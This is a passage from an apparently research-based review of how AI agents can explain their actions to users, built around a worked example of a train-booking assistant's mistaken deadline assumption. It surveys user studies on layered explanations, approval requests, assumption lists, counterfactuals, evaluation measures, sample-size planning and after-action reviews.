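*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes a test of this approach. Thirty-two people read about the data behind a program that recommends homes, then wrote a critique of the program. They saw a summary or a detailed explanation, shown either all at once or in steps. People who got the detail in steps wrote the best critiques and reported about as much mental effort as people who read summaries. The same detail shown all at once didn't consistently produce better critiques than a summary.

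This study was small, with 32 people divided among four versions, and the researcher's description gives no scores. Participants also had to write a critique, which gave them a reason to keep opening steps. Travellers have no such reason, and many will never open more than the first layer.

People preferred the summaries even though these led to weaker critiques. A company that chose its design by asking customers which one they liked would therefore remove the detail that helps them most. The first layer of the ticket explanation could have the same problem, since "I found you a train that suits your day" is more pleasant to read than an assumption that may be wrong.

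Layers also move some of the effort from reading to navigating. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, some people missed errors because they didn't open every screenshot when several supported the same point. The first layer should therefore include the claim the traveller is most likely to dispute, which for the ticket is the arrival time.

### Explaining only when it matters

A builder can also reduce how often the assistant explains itself. Asking for approval at every step gives the most control in theory, but it is slow. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median for the linked version was 33 seconds per request. At that rate, approving each of the seven events in the ticket run would take about four minutes, and approving all 59 actions in a median coding session would take more than half an hour.

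People who face that many requests may stop reading them. The direct evidence for this is weaker than confident talk about approval fatigue suggests. Shi and DiFranzo argue the point from earlier research and public documents, without data from users. Hossain and colleagues' participants made only 12 decisions each, which is too few to show much about habit. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed do take shortcuts in everyday work, but the researchers didn't measure how many errors got through.

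Unrequested help can add mental work even when it doesn't block anything. Pu and colleagues tested a panel that sat beside a working agent and pointed out decisions the agent had made. The 16 participants spent less time switching to other things and noticed gaps in their own instructions. But they reported more mental work, especially when suggestions came too often or concerned steps too far ahead.

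Shi and DiFranzo recommend saving people's attention for actions that are important and hard to undo, are very uncertain, or affect someone else. A request to approve a payment, for example, is too late if it comes after the payment. Of the 63 papers and other public sources on agents that they reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring records, but only 6 clearly described where people could step in to stop an action. Some builders may have such controls without describing them publicly.

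A simple version of this rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that an assumption is wrong, L is what the mistake would cost, and c is the cost of interrupting. If there were an even chance that the traveller didn't need to arrive by 10:00, the expected loss would be half of £95, or £47.50. That easily justifies a 30-second question before E7. A question about whether £140 is below £150 would not be worth asking.

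An assistant that asks only when an agent expresses doubt would have bought the ticket without asking, because the calendar agent wrote "arrive by 10:00" as though it were settled. Adding triggers that don't depend on the agent's judgement would be safer. For example, ordinary code could pause any purchase that costs more than twice the cheapest fare found. That rule would have paused this purchase, since the £140 ticket cost more than three times the cheapest fare of £45.

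The rule will also produce unnecessary questions, such as when the cheap train arrives after the meeting. If most questions are unnecessary, travellers will again start tapping "yes" out of habit. The builder has to adjust the threshold using real bookings, and no fixed number will suit both a student and someone whose employer pays.

### Separating out assumptions

Requirements and assumptions need different treatment. The traveller can recognise the requirement to arrive in time for the meeting because they set it, but they can't spot the assumption about coffee by rereading their request, since the assistant added it.

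Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study praised the list of assumptions, and two of them used it to find errors. One liked that it showed other options, because a list of sources leads the reader down the same path the agent took. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two of the 12 people in the first study noticed this assumption from the ordinary record.

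A list of assumptions can also be too short. Some participants in the third study worried that a task with few or no listed assumptions was missing something, which is reasonable because almost every task leaves something open. But listing every assumption would make the list too long again and fill it with true but useless entries, such as "I assumed that you want a seat" or "I assumed that the meeting is still happening."

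The bigger obstacle is that the researchers wrote these lists by hand. To generate them, software would have to detect that "arrive by 10:00" was a guess and not an instruction. Sun and colleagues' method for finding such decisions had only limited success, so an automatic list would probably miss many of them.

### Maps of long runs

Even a good summary of a run with hundreds of results may leave out what the reader needs, and a reader who didn't watch the run may not know what to ask. Suh and colleagues built Atlas, which draws a run as a tree. Each branch is a direction the agent followed, postponed or rejected, and the reader can select it to see why.

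Fourteen researchers tested Atlas. Each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one using Atlas and the other using a chat window with a document viewer. The runs lasted about 84 minutes and produced 170 items on average. Median workload was 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas and 12.0 with the chat window and viewer, and 13 of the 14 researchers reported a lower workload with Atlas. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why.

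The ordinary record also contained the rejected and postponed directions, but people often failed to notice them among the other text. Suh and colleagues attributed this to how readable the record was, not to how much information it held.

The results are ratings and preferences, so they don't show that people understood the runs more accurately. Three people found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary tools, because the map gave them more places to get lost, and some needed time to learn the map. Learning it may be worthwhile for a researcher who reviews long runs every week, but it makes little sense for someone buying a train ticket, for whom a list of three trains with two crossed out would be enough.

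### The case against hiding detail

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide what the reader doesn't see at first, and that decision can hide an error. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a short summary of many steps can leave out the decisive one. In the music study, accurate but incomplete explanations left people with some of the worst understanding. In the browser study, the flowchart was tidy, but people using it missed the most errors.

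This is a strong argument against deleting detail, but a weaker one for showing people all of it. Participants in the browser study could open the full record and still missed errors. Supporting detail can itself be reassuring. One participant accepted a wrong answer because there was evidence for every criterion they could think of. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others in which very detailed explanations of medical advice increased both trust and overreliance, while short or missing ones reduced both. Neither amount of detail on its own led people to trust the advice only when it was right.

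So the full record should remain available, and the first layer should contain the details most likely to be wrong and expensive. The agent that did the work is badly placed to choose those details. The calendar agent had already treated 10:00 as a fact, so it would have had no reason to mention the coffee. A separate program could instead compare the shared plan with the traveller's request and calendar, and put any difference that affected the price in the first layer.

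## Testing whether the explanation worked

A builder who has put the 10:00 deadline where travellers will see it still has to test with readers whether they understand it, because checking the card against the log can only show whether it is true. The result depends a good deal on what the builder measures.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | Test for the ticket card | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
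| Liking | How satisfied are you with this explanation? | People can like a false explanation |
| Recall | What arrival time did the assistant use? | A reader can repeat "10:00" without knowing that it raised the price |
| Predicting a new case | Your next host suggests lunch before the meeting. What will the assistant do? | Whether the reader would notice that this ticket is wrong |
| Finding planted errors | Does anything on this card contradict the log? | How hard people look when nobody has told them to expect errors |
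| Accepting right outcomes and rejecting wrong ones | Would you keep this ticket or cancel it? | Whether the reader chose for a good reason |
| Match of confidence to accuracy | How sure are you that you chose correctly, from 50% to 100%? | Usefulness, since someone who guesses and admits it scores perfectly |
| Time and workload | How long did it take, and how hard was it? | Whether a fast reader understood the card or skipped it |

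For a single ticket, the most important measure is whether people keep it when it is right and cancel it when it is wrong. The builder has to report both rates, because a traveller who cancels everything will cancel every wrong ticket. For someone who will use the assistant every week, being able to predict what it will do is at least as important. Prediction is also harder to fake than recall, because the answer isn't printed on the card.

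Asking people how confident they are as a percentage is useful for checking whether they are overconfident. If travellers say they are 90% sure on average but judge only 60% of tickets correctly, they are overconfident by 30 points. Most studies use a five-point scale instead, which can show that confidence rose but not whether it is now too high.

### Why satisfaction can't stand in for understanding

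Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) show in *Features of Explainability* that it is risky to test an explanation only by asking people whether they liked it. They tested 127 people on a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on gender, weight, number of drinks, time spent drinking, and whether the person had a full stomach.

Participants first judged 40 cases, and the app showed its decision after each answer. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that Sarah would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another group saw a causal explanation, for example that she was over the limit because she drank 4 units. A third group saw only the decision. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help, and rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app.

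| Explanation | Correct predictions, both halves | Satisfaction (8–40) | Trust (8–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Decision only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The only statistically significant difference in predictions was between the top and bottom rows. For both ratings, the only significant difference was between the counterfactual and causal explanations. A company that went by the average ratings would have chosen to show people no explanation rather than a causal one, although people who read causal explanations predicted slightly better, if anything, than people who got no explanation.

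The causal explanations may have scored badly because they repeated a number that was already on the screen. The questionnaire also asks people to judge their own understanding, and they can be wrong when they agree with a statement like "From the explanation, I understand how the app works". Warren and colleagues describe a 2021 study by van der Waa and others of an app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw the rule behind the advice rated their understanding of the app higher than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting its advice. They also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong.

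Pleasant conversation can have a similar effect. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible goals, such as shopping or taking the children to a match, each worth points, and too little time for all of them. Participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination and could ask the software why some goals didn't fit together. Half chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from a template. The other half could type anything to a chat assistant, which drew on the same underlying calculations.

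People rated the chat as significantly more helpful than the templates, but those who used it made hardly better plans. Their plans scored 20.8 points out of 27, against 20.5 with the templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 66 people with the chat found the best plan, as did nine of the 65 with the templates.

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that people who asked the chat more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but found no such pattern for the templates. They take this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they engage with it. That may be true, but keener participants would probably both ask more questions and plan better. The researchers didn't measure whether the chat's summaries were correct, so some of the answers people found helpful may have been wrong.

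Confidence can also rise without much understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw one question with the model's answer, then guessed its answer to a related question. They guessed first without seeing the model's explanation of its first answer, and then again after seeing it.

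The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, an increase that a gain of two percentage points in accuracy hardly justifies. Participants apparently saw the questions twice, which may explain some of the rise in confidence.

The abstract says that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people and for AI judges, which overstates the human results. People's accuracy rose most (by six points) when the second question spelled out relevant background facts, but did not rise on average when a language model had written that question. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question, but could mislead when they only sounded relevant. For example, one person read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others and inferred from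 this how the model would judge police officers.

In the earlier evidence for self-reports, Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations removed 11% to 37% of prediction errors, but other models were making the predictions. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's human participants avoided only about 5% of errors. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Hong and Roth also tested AI judges, which improved by about 15 or 31 percentage points on average, depending on the judge. The judges could apparently decline to guess, which may have exaggerated their gains. On the questions that people answered, the judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. A builder who tests a card on a language model instead of on travellers could therefore get a much too flattering result. This problem is separate from the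 leniency of model judges when they check claims.

### When counterfactuals help

Researchers have proposed more than a hundred methods for generating counterfactual explanations, but they haven't tested most of them with users. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 117 papers, only 21% of which included any user test.

Their own study gives counterfactuals modest support. Counterfactuals raised the share of correct answers by 4.6 percentage points over showing the decision alone, or about two more correct answers in every 40. They had also expected counterfactuals to beat causal explanations, but the difference of 2.2 points could be due to chance. Each counterfactual also included a number of drinks that would have been under the limit, so it is hard to know whether the "what if" form helped or just this extra fact.

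Between the first and second halves, people got better at cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, which each had two possible values, but not at cases that depended on drinks, weight or time. This was true whichever explanation they saw, so the improvement probably came from practice. For a booking assistant, this suggests that people will learn "a time in a message can become your deadline" more easily than a rule about how many minutes before a meeting a train has to arrive.

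The user study in *ACTER*, the method that shows how different earlier actions would have avoided a failure, was closer to explaining an agent's run than the alcohol study, where one number had to cross one threshold. Sixty people saw ten crashes by a simulated self-driving car. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Everyone then looked at nine new crashes without explanations.

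| | Told what the car should have done | Told only which action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Found a way to avoid the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

If the two groups were the same size, they differed by one correct answer in 270 in the first row and by four in the second. People who saw the full counterfactuals were still more confident that they understood the car.

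Counterfactuals may still be useful for explaining agents despite this result. Both groups received part of the counterfactual, and no group went without an explanation, so both versions may have helped. The test was also hard, because people had to work out from ten examples what would have prevented an unfamiliar crash. A traveller who wants to know what to change about one booking has an easier task, because the change can be written on the card.

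Trapp and colleagues' comparison of causal and counterfactual explanations in smart homes and offices can't show which kind works better, because it measured only the preferences of 17 people. Participants ranked causal explanations first slightly more often than counterfactual ones, but also ranked them last more often. Much of this was personal taste. People who had said beforehand that they liked short explanations and solutions tended to choose counterfactuals, while those who liked detail and reasons tended to choose causal explanations.

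The wording of individual explanations probably mattered too. In one scene, the causal explanation was that a speaker stayed off because no rule had been executed. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would have been on if there had been no meeting, which almost anyone would find more informative. Comparing a poor example of one type with a good example of the other provides little evidence about the types themselves.

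On this evidence, a counterfactual is most likely to help when the outcome depended on one fact that the reader can recognise and change, as in "With an 11:00 arrival time, the assistant would probably have bought the £45 ticket." A counterfactual is less likely to help someone who has to work out where a long run went wrong, or who can't change the fact in question. The ticket example also doesn't explain why the assistant chose 10:00, so it shouldn't replace the cause on the card.

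### A test plan for the ticket card

A fair test would compare the card with a chronological log that contains the same facts. The card's line about an 11:00 arrival comes from re-runs, so the log must include that result too. Otherwise the builder would be testing whether extra information helps. Adding a third group that sees only the receipt would show whether either version is better than no explanation. The user study in *ACTER* couldn't show this.

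Each participant would see one version and judge 12 bookings, six of them wrong. Every booking needs a note of what the traveller wanted, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a £140 ticket is a mistake. In one booking, the traveller doesn't want coffee, so the 10:00 deadline is wrong and the expensive ticket is a mistake. In another, the traveller has promised to be there, so an equally expensive ticket is right. Pairs like this stop people from scoring well by cancelling whatever looks expensive.

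Some cards should be wrong too, like the unsupported one about price and comfort. Trapp and colleagues reminded participants before every scene that the explanations were correct, so their study couldn't test whether anyone would notice a false one. The builder should count these cards separately, since a reader can be right to keep a ticket while believing a false account of how the assistant chose it.

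After the last booking, the builder would take the cards away and describe a new trip in which the meeting starts at 14:00, the host mentions lunch at 12:30, and the cheapest train arrives at 13:30. The builder would then ask how likely the assistant is to rule out that train.

The builder has to find the correct answer by running the assistant on this trip many times. Suppose it turns such a remark into a deadline only 10% of the time, as in the invented figures earlier. A reader who is certain that it will rule out the train has overgeneralized from one mistake. A yes-or-no question would not show how certain the reader is, so it is better to ask for a percentage.

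Participants should resemble the people who will read the cards, so the test should recruit travellers who book their own tickets rather than the builder's colleagues or friends. They should read the cards on their own phones. Accounts staff would need a separate test with questions about expense claims.

The builder also has to keep people who ignore the explanation in the analysis. Fouilhé and colleagues included only participants who had used the explanation interface at least once. That makes sense for comparing two interfaces, but it would overstate how much a card helps customers, because many of them will never open it. A test that measures speed should also avoid their 15-minute limit. Both groups used about 14 minutes, so any difference in speed would have been hard to see.

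Before recruiting anyone, the builder should write down which measure they will use to judge whether the explanation worked. The obvious choice is the share of wrong tickets that people keep, reported next to the share of right tickets they keep. If the builder collects seven measures without choosing one in advance, at least one will quite often favour the card by chance.

### How many decisions the test needs

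Suppose that people keep 32.5% of wrong tickets when they read the log and 24.2% when they read the card. These are the rates at which people wrongly approved requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, with the log and with linked consequences. The number of decisions about wrong tickets that the builder needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the versions are really equally good. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, this gives

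n = 7.84 × (0.2194 + 0.1834) ÷ 0.00689 ≈ 460

Hossain and colleagues had 120 such decisions per interface. Even if all 120 had been independent, the study would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference of this size. An inconclusive result was therefore likely whether or not the linked version was better.

The number of decisions needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a fall from 55% to 32.5%, the difference between the basic prompt and the log in the same study, takes only about 70 decisions per version. If the card helped half as much as the linked version seemed to, the builder would need about 1,900. A builder with a small budget could start by comparing the card with a bare receipt, where the difference should be larger.

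The formula assumes that every decision is independent. But a careful person will tend to be careful about all six wrong tickets, so the sixth decision adds less information than the first. A common correction multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ is how strongly one person's decisions resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With m = 6 and ρ = 0.1 (an invented but plausible value), the multiplier is 1.5. The builder then needs 690 decisions per version, or 115 people instead of 77.

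The bookings have to vary as well. If all 115 people judge the same six wrong tickets, the result may be true only of those six. It is better to write several dozen and give each person a random selection.

Making half of the bookings wrong keeps the test small, but it also keeps people alert. If one booking in 20 were wrong, which is probably still more than a good assistant would get wrong, collecting 460 decisions about wrong tickets would take 9,200 decisions per version. One compromise is to run the main test with half the tickets wrong, then watch a smaller group over several weeks of real bookings to see whether they still read the cards.

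### After-action review

A test like this shows how well a card works for the average reader, but sometimes a person has to judge an agent for themselves, such as an employer deciding whether to let the booking assistant spend £150 without asking. The US Army faced a similar problem with soldiers in the mid-1970s and developed the after-action review, a guided discussion of what should have happened in an exercise, what did happen and why. A later analysis of 61 studies found that such reviews were moderately effective, though those studies were about people, not agents.

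*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method for one person assessing an AI agent. A facilitator leads the reviewer through seven steps, repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review. The right-hand column shows the steps applied to the ticket.

| Step | In the ticket run |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the review and how the assistant books trains |
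| 2. Explain the agent's objective | Find the cheapest train in time for the meeting |
| 3. What should happen? | "It should set 11:00 as the deadline" |
| 4. What happened? | "It set 10:00" |
| 5. Why did it happen? | The reviewer suggests a reason, then sees the explanation about coffee |
| 6. Would you let the agent make this decision for you, and what would you change? | "Not yet. It should ask before it treats a message as a deadline" |
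| 7. What have you learned overall? | The reviewer looks back over all the decisions |

In the first study, 11 students reviewed eight decisions by an agent playing a strategy game. The students knew this kind of game but had never taken a class in AI. All but one said the questions helped, often because the structure kept their thinking organised. The other student felt experienced enough to understand the agent without them. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't show that the questions helped the students judge the agent any better.

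Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran that comparison with 65 people who also knew strategy games but not AI. Everyone watched the same agent lose a game and saw the same diagrams of the moves it had considered and the outcomes it predicted. They were asked to find errors in its reasoning. The researchers had picked ten errors that the agent made naturally and exaggerated those that were hard to see. In one, the agent predicted two new soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round.

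| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched one of the ten | 17.9% | 11.6% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The paper describes people who used the review as almost six times as likely to find any given error, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of errors they found was about three times as high.

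Even so, people using the review missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and most of what they reported wasn't on the researchers' list. Some of those reports may have been fair, since they were told to report anything that seemed to be a problem. But a reviewer who approves the booking assistant after such a session has not shown that it is free of faults.

It is also unclear which part of the review helped. Both groups predicted the agent's next move before seeing it, so prediction alone can't explain the difference. People in the review group also had to say why the agent acted as it did and what they would change. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one part of the diagram before starting another. Any of these might have made them more thorough.

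The method is slow. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a tutorial, then 10 to 40 minutes on each of two decisions. That is reasonable for an employer who is about to give an agent a budget, but far too long for someone who wants to know why a train ticket cost £140.

A traveller could still do one step by telling the assistant, before opening the card, which train they had expected. Their answer would also identify the alternative that the card should explain.
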